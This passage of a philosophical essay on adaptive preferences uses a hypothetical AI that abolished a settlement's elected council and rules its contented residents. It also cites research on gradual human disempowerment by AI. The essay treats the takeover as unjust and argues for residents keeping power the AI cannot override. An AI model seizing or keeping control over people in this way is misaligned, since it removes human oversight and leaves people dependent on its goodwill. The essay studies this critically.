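One person's lack of interest also doesn't justify closing the option to others. Breakey thinks people's adapted preferences deserve respect in decisions about their own lives, but are a bad basis for distributing opportunities to other people. The old campaigner may be wise to stop wanting her seat back, since she can't have it. But her granddaughter might have different talents and a different temperament, so what was sensible for the campaigner is a poor guide to what her granddaughter should be allowed to do.

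### Power as protection

Hedonists and desire theorists can deny that power is good for people in itself and still think the settlers need it, because the AI might change. Pettit separates these two concerns. People under another agent's power have reason to worry about how likely that agent is to interfere, and a further reason to object to the power itself, however unlikely interference is. Someone who rejects the second reason still has the first.

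An invented calculation shows how much the first could matter. Suppose a council would make nobody happier, so that a year in the settlement rates 8 with or without one. At the start of each year there is a 1% chance that the AI stops caring about people for good, after which every year rates 0. Over twenty years, residents with no power can expect:

*8 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 144 points*

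If they could always prevent the disaster, they would get 160. They would still come out ahead if governing themselves made each year worse by up to about 0.8 points, through dull meetings and bad decisions. If they could prevent the disaster only half the time, that limit would fall to about 0.4 points. If they could always prevent it but the yearly risk were one in a thousand, the limit would be about 0.08.

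This argument still works after people have adapted. Power is useful to the old campaigner even if she neither wants nor enjoys it, as long as she wants dinner next year. The Stoic defence supports the same conclusion, because Breakey says people can fit their desires to their circumstances only if they can form accurate, stable expectations. If the AI could change its mind tomorrow, they might adapt to comforts they were about to lose.

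For the same reason, token power would not be enough. A council that the AI could dissolve at will would not protect the residents, and neither would control over the park's opening hours. They would need power the AI could not easily override, such as their own food supply and people who know how to run the clinic. But if the council were more likely to ruin the settlement than the AI was to turn on it, a hedonist should prefer that the AI hold the power. And if the AI could guarantee its kindness forever, she would have no reason to want protection. But people without power would find it hard to check such a guarantee and impossible to enforce it.

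### Losing influence without a takeover

People could end up like the settlers without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labor. If AI does the work, less money will go to workers by default, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

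Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of what happens. At first this might look like prosperity. People might live on government payments, enjoy low crime and excellent public services, and still vote for politicians who leave the real decisions to AI systems. The researchers compare this to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. They think that losing the ability to direct resources would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell, though a hedonist could disagree.

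She would have more trouble dismissing what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI companies might outbid humans for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only humans need. Government payments would help people who lost their wages, but would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore their citizens.

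The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. An AI that cared about people might also keep providing for them without needing anything in return, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely the worst outcome is. But those people would depend entirely on the AI's goodwill, as the settlers do. A yearly survey of their satisfaction might show nothing wrong for decades, because it would measure what they were receiving and not whether they could do anything if the AI stopped providing it.

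## Can a want be discounted without a theory of the good life?

Suppose the AI suspects that its people's wants have shrunk under its rule. It would like to give those wants less weight, but it has no list of central capabilities and doesn't trust itself to write one. It could instead use what philosophers call a procedural account, which tests a want by how it formed and not by what it is for. The AI could then discount one resident's request for gardens and honor her neighbour's identical request, without deciding whether gardens are better than votes.

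The political philosopher Rosa Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, gives a reason to want such a test. She distinguishes two kinds of respect we owe to everyone. A state that forces people to live by its list of goods denies them "primary recognition respect", because it stops them living by their own convictions. A state that forces nobody, but refuses to recognize any value in preferences that conflict with its list, still denies the people who hold those preferences "secondary recognition respect". She thinks perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people whether or not they want them, can avoid the first kind of disrespect but not the second. An AI that looked only at where a want came from would seem to avoid both, because it would tell a resident that her want had an unfortunate history without calling her idea of a good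 life wrong.

### Wants that adjust unnoticed

Elster's account suggests distrusting a want if it formed unconsciously because an option had closed. The old campaigner's indifference to politics would fail this test, but so would some harmless consolations. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who longs to compose great music, finds she lacks the talent, becomes a philosopher, and in time comes to prefer philosophy to music. If she lived in the settlement, an AI that discounted her love of philosophy and kept sending her music paper would not be helping her.

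David Enoch, a philosopher then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, points out that when someone without the talent to compose chooses philosophy, we have to ask what she prefers it to. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, her choice of philosophy over law shows no adaptation, because that preference hasn't changed. She has adapted only if she would now choose philosophy even with the talent to compose. Similarly, a resident who writes "gardens" on the yearly form may only be ranking them above a new bandstand.

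Like Colburn, Enoch doesn't think a preference is suspect merely because it formed unconsciously, but he finds a different fault in adaptation. Our reasons for wanting something normally come from what it is like. The teenager stopped wanting to compose because the wanting had become painful, which is no reason to think less of music. Enoch compares this to believing, for money, that the number of stars is even. The money may make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about the stars. Even so, he thinks adapting is often a good idea and that a preference with this fault can still be fully one's own.

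Colburn repairs Elster's test by discounting only wants whose explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has them. The campaigner's indifference might pass this test, because she could say, "I stopped caring because it hurt," and still not care.

The test misses the twenty-year-old with or without the repair, because someone who never had a council never had to get over losing one. As the people who remembered the council died, the AI would find fewer adapted wants every year, and eventually none, even though nobody had regained anything.

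### Wants that would change if the option returned

The AI could instead ask whether a person would still want something if her circumstances changed. It would distrust a resident's indifference to voting if she would come to want a vote once the council reopened. Khader includes a version of this counterfactual test in her definition of adaptive preferences. The test can detect adaptation in the young as well as the old, and it doesn't require the AI to know what anyone was thinking years ago.

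An example from Richard Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) suits the test well. A lesbian in the UK in 2012 prefers to stay unmarried because she can't marry the person she loves. Same-sex marriage became available in 2014. If she then wanted to marry, her earlier preference had depended on the law. If she still didn't, perhaps because she thought marriage was a bad institution, the test would give no reason to discount her preference.

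The AI couldn't apply this test just by asking the old campaigner. She sincerely says she wouldn't want a seat even if the council reopened, but her answer reflects how she ranks the options now. The test concerns what she would want after the council had been open for a while, which might depend on how long the AI waited before checking and how well the council governed.

Even perfect predictions would leave a deeper problem. Suppose the AI knew two things about a resident:

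- With the council closed, she prefers the AI's rule to self-government.
- With the council open, she would prefer self-government to the AI's rule.

By this test, the AI should discount her present preference because it would change if the council opened. But it should also discount the preference she would then have, because that one would change back if the council closed. Each preference fits the circumstances in which she has it, and the test alone gives no reason to favor either one.

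The AI might decide between the conflicting preferences by trusting the one people have when they have more options. But if it opened a casino, some residents would become keen gamblers, and few of us would conclude that their earlier lack of interest in gambling was a defect. To treat the council differently from the casino, the AI would have to think the council was a better thing to want. It might instead trust people who had tried both arrangements. The older residents have, and most of them now ask for gardens, though perhaps only because they experienced the AI's rule second.

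The test also accepts the indifference of people whose adaptation is permanent. If ten years of self-government wouldn't revive a woman's interest, she would pass, while a neighbour who would recover in a month would fail. The test would therefore treat indifference as more trustworthy the longer the effect of losing the council lasted.

### Wants that injustice has shaped

Enoch's own test concerns the moral history of a want. He starts from the puzzle that consent matters a great deal but is sometimes suspect. An owner's consent turns what would have been theft into a gift. Oppressed people sometimes consent to their oppression, but that doesn't make it acceptable. Enoch thinks consent matters because people's lives go better when they shape those lives themselves, so he looks for what stops a preference from being a person's own.

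Enoch's main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this preference wholeheartedly, but that could just show how deep the oppression goes. Enoch locates the problem in the preference's causal history. A woman under no such pressure might go hungry for her husband out of love, and he would not call that a failure of autonomy. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's own rights shaped it "in the appropriate way".

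By this test, the fox who can't reach the grapes has no complaint. But if the grapes were rightfully his and someone had put them out of reach, his new distaste for them would not be fully his own. The failed composer can keep her philosophy, since lacking talent is not an injustice, but the old campaigner's indifference is suspect if the AI wronged her by taking power.

Enoch can also distinguish between the wants of a single person. He imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano, and coming to love playing it. The kidnapping is part of the history of this preference, but its injustice is incidental, so the love of the piano is his own. A settler who took up roses because her evenings were suddenly free is in a similar position. The AI could honor her love of roses while discounting her preference for roses over a vote.

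Enoch concedes that he can't say exactly when injustice shapes a preference in the appropriate way. He also holds that a preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the larger its part in producing the preference. But people can make such preferences their own. If the campaigner came to understand how she lost interest in politics, and then endorsed her indifference, the AI might have to take it at face value again.

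Discounting a want in Enoch's sense does not entitle anyone to override it. He separates living by one's own deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation, from having the last word, which he calls sovereignty. The hungry woman's choice is still hers, even though it doesn't express commitments that are truly her own. He concludes that one of the usual reasons against interfering weakens or perhaps disappears, but that sovereignty, the harm that interventions do and the difficulty of knowing anyone's history may still count against it.

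#### Bad luck and later generations

Deprivation can have the same effect on people's wants without being anyone's fault. Suppose that in a second settlement, an epidemic killed everyone who knew how to govern, and the AI stepped in because nobody else could. A generation later, its residents might have lost interest in self-government through the same psychological process. Enoch treats injustice as only one of several things that can make a preference less autonomous. But he accepts that if no injustice caused the hardship and people feel no inner conflict, their preferences may have no autonomy deficit. The AI would then discount the first settlement's indifference to politics but honor the second's.

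Children born under the AI's rule are a harder case for Enoch's account. The injustice must usually be toward the person whose preference it shaped, and the AI took power from the twenty-year-old's grandparents before she was born. But the hungry woman was also born into the system that wronged her, so Enoch could say that the AI wrongs each new resident by ruling her without giving her a say. He would then have to hold that she has a right to a say even though she is comfortable and doesn't want one.

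Enoch agrees that a full version of his account would need a theory of injustice, though he thinks we can often rely on clear cases in practice. Seizing power from an elected council is a clear case of injustice, but governing a contented twenty-year-old kindly is not. So the AI would need a theory of justice instead of a theory of the good life. If the theory of justice explained people's rights by what they need to live well, the AI would need both.

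#### A system that satisfies the wants it creates

One of Pettigrew's two objections is that oppression can produce preferences that seem perfectly autonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't overcome the oppression that way, so he grudgingly joins an activist group, and over the years collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now choose it even if he could win by himself. Oppression shaped this preference, and not incidentally, since the group exists to fight oppression. Yet it would be strange to tell him that his solidarity wasn't really his. Enoch might answer that the man has made the preference his own, but that answer depends heavily on a process Enoch leaves largely unexplained.

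Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. A system might give people exactly the preferences it goes on to satisfy. Whether that system is unjust depends partly on whether people get what they want, not counting defective wants. But on Enoch's account, whether their wants are defective depends on whether the system is unjust. Pettigrew thinks there may be no answer, not just that it would be hard to find. His example is a society in which women learn to be somewhat altruistic and men somewhat self-centred, and everyone gets a role that suits them. The settlement, which has gardens for people who have learned to want them, could be another example.

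The AI could avoid circular reasoning about the older residents by looking at what they wanted before it arrived, because abolishing the council plainly went against that. Their grandchildren had no wants before it arrived, so to say that its rule is unjust to them, the AI would need a standard of justice that doesn't depend on their preferences, such as Pettit's objection to unchecked power. That would avoid the circularity, but the AI would be judging the grandchildren by a political ideal that most of them may not share.

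### Room to make up one's mind

Pettigrew returns to the problem in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), where he suggests looking at how unjust pressure works. His example is Holt, who never wanted children but agrees to have one because society and a partner make childlessness too costly. Raising the child changes Holt's mind. Games that once looked dull turn out to be a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, even though the preference behind it arose under injustice, because Holt came to value parenthood by paying close attention to it.

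Pettigrew contrasts this with two other mechanisms. Some people come to have self-denying preferences because others punish them for wanting anything for themselves, and sincerely having the approved preference is safer than faking it. Other people live among books, schools and families that all teach the same view, for example that a life without work is worthless, and lack access to other ways of thinking. In both cases, he says, people have less room or fewer resources for making up their own minds.

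The AI punishes nobody for wanting a vote, so the first mechanism doesn't operate in the settlement. The second might, if the AI's schools never mention self-government. Attention explains why a gardener's love of roses is her own, but it can't explain the twenty-year-old's indifference to a council, because she has never had one to pay attention to, unlike the man who sat on the council for nine years and hated it. The old campaigner is harder to place, since she knew the alternative well and nobody threatened her.

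Terlazzo's *Adaptive preferences and children's options* also looks at what a person had to choose from. In her account, a preference is autonomous only if the person developing it encountered alternatives that were valuable and live, meaning that she could really take them up. A preference can meet this condition whatever its content. If a woman decides that her husband should make all the family's decisions, Terlazzo would defer to her fully if she had such alternatives when she formed that view.

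This handles several cases that are difficult for Enoch. The twenty-year-old's indifference to voting fails because she never had a live alternative to it, whether or not anyone wronged her. Indifference in the settlement that suffered the epidemic fails for the same reason. The campaigner once had a live alternative, but it was gone by the time she lost interest, so her indifference probably fails too.

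The difficulty is in deciding which options are "valuable". The AI could point out that the twenty-year-old grew up with a hundred live and worthwhile options, including music, gardening and friendship. To say that she still lacked one that mattered, Terlazzo has to count taking part in government among the options worth having. Terlazzo calls the account indirectly substantive because it judges the alternatives and not the preference itself. This is a much weaker claim than that everyone ought to vote, but it is still a claim about what is good.

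The test may also discount too many wants. A violin maker's daughter might grow up in the workshop, never seriously consider another trade, and become superb at this one. If her family left her no real alternatives, her devotion to violins fails the test, just as the twenty-year-old's indifference to politics does. We could say that her lack of alternatives didn't matter because making violins is such a good life, but then we would be judging the preference by its content after all.

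Terlazzo (2014), in *Children, Adults, and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks that adults and children need different treatment. One example is Elisa, a poor woman who eats only after her husband has eaten enough and so often goes hungry. Elisa may regard self-sacrifice as the highest good, or her husband may need the food for the heavy work that supports the family. Either way, Terlazzo thinks others should respect her autonomy by engaging with her own convictions. Her daughter hasn't yet settled on a way of life, and there is no general presumption against paternalism toward children. Others should therefore promote the daughter's autonomy, so that she doesn't form a preference like Elisa's just because she lacks better options.

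So the AI might owe the old campaigner deference while owing her youngest grandchildren a chance to develop other wants. That wouldn't settle how to treat the twenty-year-old, an adult whose preferences formed in a childhood the AI controlled. Terlazzo leaves open when coercion would be permissible for children's sake, and what to do when promoting children's autonomy conflicts with respecting that of the adults around them.

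### Doubts about the whole search

Some philosophers think that what looks like a defective want usually isn't one. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Harriet Baber (2017) argues that critics who worry about satisfying "deformed" preferences misunderstand what a preference is. She thinks the deprived women in Nussbaum's examples are making sensible choices among bad options. They don't prefer their lives to better ones, and would choose differently if they had better options and knew about them. A theory that measures welfare by preferences can therefore explain why they are badly off. Baber adds that if people do acquire a taste for bad conditions, they are typically better off having that taste satisfied.

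*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows the marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good, but she can't feed the girl, whose survival depends on a husband with money. Classifying this as an adaptive preference would direct help at the mother's mind instead of her lack of food, and would risk not believing her about her own situation. Khader calls this mistake "psychologizing the structural", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. Enoch also excludes such choices among bad options from his account, and notes that choosing the best of them isn't consent to having only those options.

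Baber's point fits the resigned resident, who still wants a vote, and the twenty-year-old, if she would want a vote once she knew what having one was like. It fits the campaigner less well, because she knows exactly what a council is and would now turn down a seat. On Baber's view, the AI should probably let her have her gardens.

Donald Bruckner would defend the campaigner more directly. His *In defense of adaptive preferences (2009)* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person appraises them. This test works for the failed composer, who can look back on her change of heart and be glad of it. It is less reassuring in the settlement case, because people's appraisals can adapt too. Pettigrew describes a gay man in a religious community who comes to prefer relationships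 with women, then to prefer being someone who prefers them, and so on at each higher level. His preferences at every level have adjusted to what was available, so his approval of his own preference is not an independent check on it.

Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). He argues that if the usual examples are problematic (he doesn't say whether they are), it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Two sisters in the settlement illustrate why someone might think so. One lost interest in politics after the council closed, and the other found politics boring even when the council was open. Both now ask for gardens. If having no vote is bad for the first sister, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be bad for the second just because her boredom began earlier.

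*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive mistake, in which people keep giving what sounds like the same reason for a preference while changing what it means. For instance, when the campaigner first wanted "a say", she might have meant the power to overrule whoever governed. If she now tells her neighbours that she has a say because she fills in a form every year, she has redefined the term so that she no longer seems to have lost anything. Someone who admits that she has no say and no longer cares has not made this mistake, however thoroughly she has adapted.

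Enoch would partly agree with Dorsey, since he too thinks adaptation alone doesn't make a preference less one's own. But the sisters' histories could still matter. Closing the council produced one sister's indifference to it, so the AI can't cite that indifference to defend the closure, which is Elster's point about the fox.

### What a want's history can settle

The tests agree about some residents and disagree about others.

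| Resident | Elster | Counterfactual test | Enoch | Terlazzo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former councillor who hated the work | Honor his dislike | Honor it | Honor it | Honor it |
| Composer turned philosopher | Discount her preference for philosophy | Discount it if she would return to music given the talent | Honor it | Honor it if she had other live and valuable options |
| Old campaigner | Discount her indifference to politics | Discount it if it would fade under a new council | Discount it if the takeover wronged her | Discount it if the council had gone before she lost interest |
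| Twenty-year-old | Honor her indifference | Discount it if she would come to want a vote | Discount it if ruling her without a say wrongs her | Discount it if a say in government is a valuable option that she never had |

The AI could apply the first row using facts about the past. The two tests in the last row that look beyond psychology depend on whether people are entitled to a say in government, or should at least have the option, and research into the twenty-year-old's childhood can't establish that.

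History can also show that the campaigner's indifference is poor evidence about what she lost. But discounting that indifference does not mean she wants a council. The AI still has to decide what to do, without a usable answer from her.

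## Must the benefactor decide what human flourishing is?

To do more for the old campaigner than plant the gardens she asks for, the AI needs some idea of what would be better for her, and she no longer supplies one. Correcting for adaptation may require a standard of flourishing, meaning a statement of what a good or minimally good human life contains, but the benefactor doesn't necessarily have to write that standard. A building inspector, for example, needs a standard of safety but applies a code that other people wrote.

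### Why some standard is hard to avoid

Nussbaum defends the need for a standard by imagining different versions of the SEWA videos, which encouraged poor women to see that they had more options. If the videos had taught the women to hide indoors all day, or to believe that they deserved beatings, their preferences might have changed just as much, but nobody would call it progress. Nussbaum concludes that we approve of the real videos because we already think self-respect and economic agency are important goods. Jessica Begon discusses this argument in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) and agrees that looking only at how a preference formed is not enough.

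Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, similarly suggests that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. The alternative is to define them as preferences that people do not hold autonomously, which would let a benefactor identify them and still respect many different ideas of the good. Khader uses cases from gender and development work to argue that such accounts pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions poor guidance.

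The argument has a limit. I can return a stolen bicycle without any opinion about whether cycling is good for its owner. The AI took the council from the older residents and could likewise give it back for that reason, which requires a view about justice but not about flourishing. But it took nothing in that sense from the twenty-year-old, and in the settlement that suffered the epidemic it took nothing from anyone. A benefactor who wants to do more than return what it took needs at least a rough idea of what people are worse off without.

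### Nussbaum's list

The best-known standard is Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The settlement does well on most of these. Its people are healthy, safe and sociable, and they have plenty of time for play and gardening.

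Nussbaum has justified the list in two ways. According to Terlazzo, she began in 1992 with what she called Aristotelian essentialism, the view that certain functions define a human life and that governments should make them possible for everyone. Even then, she wanted governments to endorse only a basic outline, because people disagree so much about what makes a life excellent. By 1998 she was following the philosopher John Rawls and presenting the list as a political agreement. Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the good life, so its basic principles should be ones they can all accept for their own reasons.

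To find such an agreement, Nussbaum wants people to test their moral judgments against their ideas of a flourishing life and revise both until the two are consistent. She hopes that people from many cultures who do this will converge on the same basic capabilities.

Terlazzo doubts that Nussbaum ever completed the change, because she kept describing the capabilities as what makes a life "fully human". Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's list too often resembles the Declaration of Independence, which presents it as a truth that all men are created equal, implying that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. The US Constitution, by contrast, gives each state two senators, and a citizen who dislikes this can treat it as a way of sharing a country.

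The AI could give either of two reasons for reopening the council. It could say that people who live together need a way to settle disputes that doesn't depend on one party's goodwill, or that a life without political participation is less than fully human. A contented resident might find the first reason unnecessary, but if the AI gave the second, it would be telling her that something is wrong with the life she has been enjoying.

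### Whose desires count

Nussbaum gives people's own desires a small part in justifying the list. She thinks people judge more reliably when others respect them as equals, nobody intimidates them, and they can learn about the world without being in desperate need. But as Begon explains, Nussbaum treats such informed desires as a useful check on the list, not as what makes it correct, so she sides with the list when the two conflict.

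Suppose one young resident wants a vote because her mother always talked about wanting one, and her friend doesn't want one because the friend's mother never mentioned it. Neither has thought about it much. Nussbaum would count the first resident's desire as support for putting political control on the list, and would not count her friend's lack of desire as a reason to leave it off, although the two attitudes are equally a matter of habit.

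Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that her list of capabilities includes items that many women have not wanted for themselves. She argues that anyone who defends a universal norm has to treat some desires as more important than others, and some as a bad basis for policy. She also limits the paternalism by asking governments to offer capabilities without requiring anyone to use them.

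The list is supposed to come from agreement among people with reliable preferences, but Nussbaum seems to count people's preferences as reliable only if they value what is on the list. Begon calls this a vicious circle, because the theory then seems to apply only to people who already accept it. She compares a celibate monk with an asexual person. The monk presents no difficulty, because he sees the value of sexual satisfaction even though he gives it up. But an asexual person may think that the opportunity for it is no part of a good life. A theorist who had put that opportunity on the list would have to remove it or declare the person's preference unreliable, and nothing the person said could force the theorist to remove it.

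Begon tries to avoid the circularity by asking whether people have had a capability instead of whether they value it. She thinks we should discount someone's rejection of economic independence if they never had the chance to be independent, but not if they had that chance and still think independence is unimportant.

She also distinguishes a person's interests from what she is entitled to, and a preference can be a bad guide to either. A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children may be doing exactly what serves her interests, given how little food she has, particularly if her children will look after her later. But it would be absurd to infer that widows are entitled to less food than widowers. We can refuse to base a food policy on her preference without calling her irrational. In the same way, the AI could accept that roses are the best use of the twenty-year-old's afternoons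 and still refuse to treat her indifference to voting as evidence about what people in the settlement are owed.

The old campaigner is harder to classify, because Begon describes the test in two slightly different ways. In one passage, the test is whether a person lacked the opportunity when she formed the preference. In another, it is whether she has ever experienced the opportunity. The campaigner had a say for years, lost it, and only then stopped caring, so her indifference would count under the second version but not the first.

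Begon's list also changes with the times. She thinks that someone in the sixteenth century with ordinary health for the period had no claim to better, whereas an equally unhealthy Indian widow in 1944 did, because by then people could reasonably expect more. This is sensible for medicine, but applied to power it could let a ruler lower the standard by waiting. After a century of the AI's rule, perhaps nobody in the settlement would expect to take part in government. Begon could answer that what people may reasonably expect depends partly on what is feasible, and that the AI could reopen the council at any time. But if the whole population had adapted, people would find it difficult to separate what they may reasonably expect from what they have come to expect.

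### A vaguer standard and a conversation

Khader thinks a benefactor should begin with much less than Nussbaum's list. In her 2011 book, she proposes "deliberative perfectionism", which assumes some idea of what is good for people, but a vague and minimal one. It might go little further than saying that people need food, safety and some kind of relationship with others. The benefactor then works out the details with the people concerned by discussing what flourishing would mean in their lives, what stands in its way, and which changes would help.

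The book defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and that we believe people might be persuaded to change if they examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of circumstance.

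In an article a year later, she requires only a loose causal connection between the preference and the oppression under which it formed. It is enough, for instance, that the preference would disappear if the person encountered better conditions or learned more facts. The two definitions usually give the same result, but the earlier one depends on what benefactors believe about persuasion, and the later one on what would actually happen. Suppose the campaigner would win every argument against reopening the council, then drift back to its meetings within a year of its reopening. The later definition clearly covers her, but an AI that had argued with her might conclude that the earlier one does not. The definitions may also give different results for the settlement that suffered the epidemic, where conditions were bad but nobody was oppressing anyone when the council ended.

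The conversation is meant to protect people from three mistakes that outsiders often make, whatever standard they bring. One is "psychologizing the structural", such as trying to change the values of the mother who married off her daughter when what she needed was food. Similarly, a resident of the settlement may write "gardens" every year only because the AI has never approved anything more ambitious.

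Outsiders also misread trade-offs because they treat flourishing as a single quantity, when people may have to give up one part of it to keep another. Khader describes a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV. She cares about her health and can stand up for herself, but she depends on him for income and physical security, and making him angry would put both at risk. A health campaign that taught her to value her body more would not have addressed her reason for taking the risk.

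The last mistake is to confuse an unfamiliar way of living well with deprivation. An outsider might pity the residents for having no private cars, even though they walk everywhere and like it. A very detailed standard makes this mistake hard to avoid, which is one reason for Khader to prefer a vague one.

She also argues that deprived people usually fail to want what is good for them only in some areas of life, and that they resist in others. The old campaigner, for example, has given up on politics but might still argue for hours with the AI about how it teaches her grandson mathematics. A benefactor who noticed this could start there, by asking whether other grandparents had similar complaints and would like to decide together what the school teaches, and within a few months the campaigner might be running something like a committee.

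### Objections to Khader

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Ann Cudd admired much of Khader's book but disagreed with its treatment of autonomy. Khader argues that if benefactors thought of adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, they would wrongly encourage people to abandon their own systems of value. Cudd replies that Khader is drawing a conclusion about what adaptive preferences are from premises about how we should treat people. A patient may be confused even if his doctor has good reasons not to tell him so.

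Cudd adds that denying the problem of autonomy makes people more dependent on benefactors. If they have nothing to gain from thinking more independently about their situation, they seem to need outsiders to improve it for them. Khader had hoped to show that deprived people are capable agents. Her conversations give people an active part, but the benefactor still starts them.

Cudd also thinks that Khader doesn't clearly distinguish choices from preferences. Khader says that a person can act rationally on an adaptive preference, and that in such cases a benefactor should change only the person's conditions. Cudd asks why anyone would then call the preference adaptive. The woman at risk of HIV wants to be safe from both the disease and her husband. Nothing is wrong with wanting that, but she can't have both.

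I think Cudd has the stronger argument, but the disagreement affects the label more than the help the woman would get, because Khader and Cudd would both start by changing her circumstances.

The conversation itself can also do harm. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that "preference" covers beliefs, choices, desires and values, which need different treatment. A resident who believes that the old council was corrupt can check its accounts, but one who values obedience to the AI may have built her sense of who she is around it. Trying to change such a value can cause lasting distress and leave her less able to act. Some values are also sacred, meaning that people regard even weighing them against other things as a violation. If some residents had come to revere the AI, inviting them to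 discuss the pros and cons of its rule could hurt them before anyone had changed their mind.

#### People who do not want to flourish

Khader's answer to the charge of paternalism relies on people generally wanting to flourish. If they do, a benefactor that helps them work out how to flourish is serving a desire they already have. But she admits that some people really do not want to flourish, and that these are the difficult cases for her theory. A resident might understand what taking part in government would add to his life, agree that it would make his life better, and still prefer not to take part.

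Cudd suggests looking at what adaptive preferences do to other people. Someone who accepts an oppressive arrangement can help keep it in place for everyone else. In the settlement, each contented resident who asks for a garden makes it easier for the AI to ignore the few who ask for a vote. The AI could therefore reopen the council for those few without deciding whether the man in bed would be better off getting up. They have already told it what they want, though it would still need a view about what it owes them.

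This helps only when someone else is losing out. If everyone in the settlement preferred to stay in bed, the AI would have no one to act for, except perhaps the children.

#### Combining flourishing with autonomy

Khader's own definition of adaptive preferences gives some reason to think that autonomy matters. She exempts any preference that a person would keep under better conditions, even a harmful one. This exemption would be strange if only flourishing counted, since the preference would still do just as much harm. It makes more sense if a preference that someone would keep even with good alternatives is really her own and deserves respect for that reason.

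Autonomy is not enough by itself either. Terlazzo's test discounts the violin maker's daughter's love of violins because she had no real alternative, but nobody wants a benefactor to investigate her. A mixed account discounts a preference only when it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no real alternatives when she formed it. It does not discount the daughter's love of violins, because her life is going well. It also does not discount the preference of a woman who looked seriously at other ways of living before choosing an order that requires severe fasting, because she had alternatives.

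The account leaves open whose view of the alternatives matters. Consider a severely depressed man who prefers not to seek help. He has seriously considered a few alternatives, but everyone else thinks they are as worthless as the one he chose. On a strict version of the account, the alternatives must really be valuable, so others may question his preference. On a lenient version, it is enough that he thought them worth considering, so the preference is his own and others should leave it alone. The strict version catches more of the preferences that trap people but gives people less authority over their own lives. For an AI benefactor that nobody can overrule, the lenient version is probably safer, because the AI would have fewer occasions to judge people's options worthless.

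The twenty-year-old had no real alternative on either version. The AI would therefore have to decide whether a comfortable life without a say falls below basic flourishing, and Khader's minimal standard is too vague to settle that. Making the standard more detailed would bring the AI closer to writing a list like Nussbaum's.

### How a standard can misjudge contented people

Early versions of Nussbaum's own list show how such a standard can go wrong. They included the exercise of the five senses, and Nussbaum held that people need every item to flourish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) points out, this implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. Since about 2000, she has referred more generally to being able to use the senses, which a blind person can do by hearing and touch.

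The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks the fault is not only in the wording. In her view, capability theorists treat a physical disability as the absence of a basic good. They must therefore see a disabled person who likes her life as preferring a worse life to a better one, so they dismiss her testimony as adaptive. But whether disability makes life worse is the question in dispute, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence about it. Barnes argues that anyone who wants to dismiss that testimony needs independent evidence.

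Survey results give her argument some support. Most people with disabilities report a high quality of life, far higher than non-disabled people guess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Avram Hiller reviewed the research in 2023 and found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. He also found that most studies show them rating their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower for certain disabilities, so the scholars who claimed there was no difference were wrong.

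Begon thinks Barnes is unfair to capability theorists, who have no reason to discount what deaf and blind people say, since these people have and value the capability to use their senses. Many deaf people see nothing tragic in being unable to hear music and consider sign language as valuable as speech. They demand an end to exclusion, poor schooling and stigma, which few people describe as an enriching part of being deaf. Begon adds that some conditions, such as chronic pain, do remove central capabilities however well society treats the people who have them.

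Barnes's view suggests that living without power is more like being shut out of school because one is deaf than like being deaf. She distrusts preferences that arise from social wrongs rather than from features of the person, such as sex or disability. The settlers lack a vote because of who governs them, so her defense of disabled people's testimony doesn't automatically extend to the settlers.

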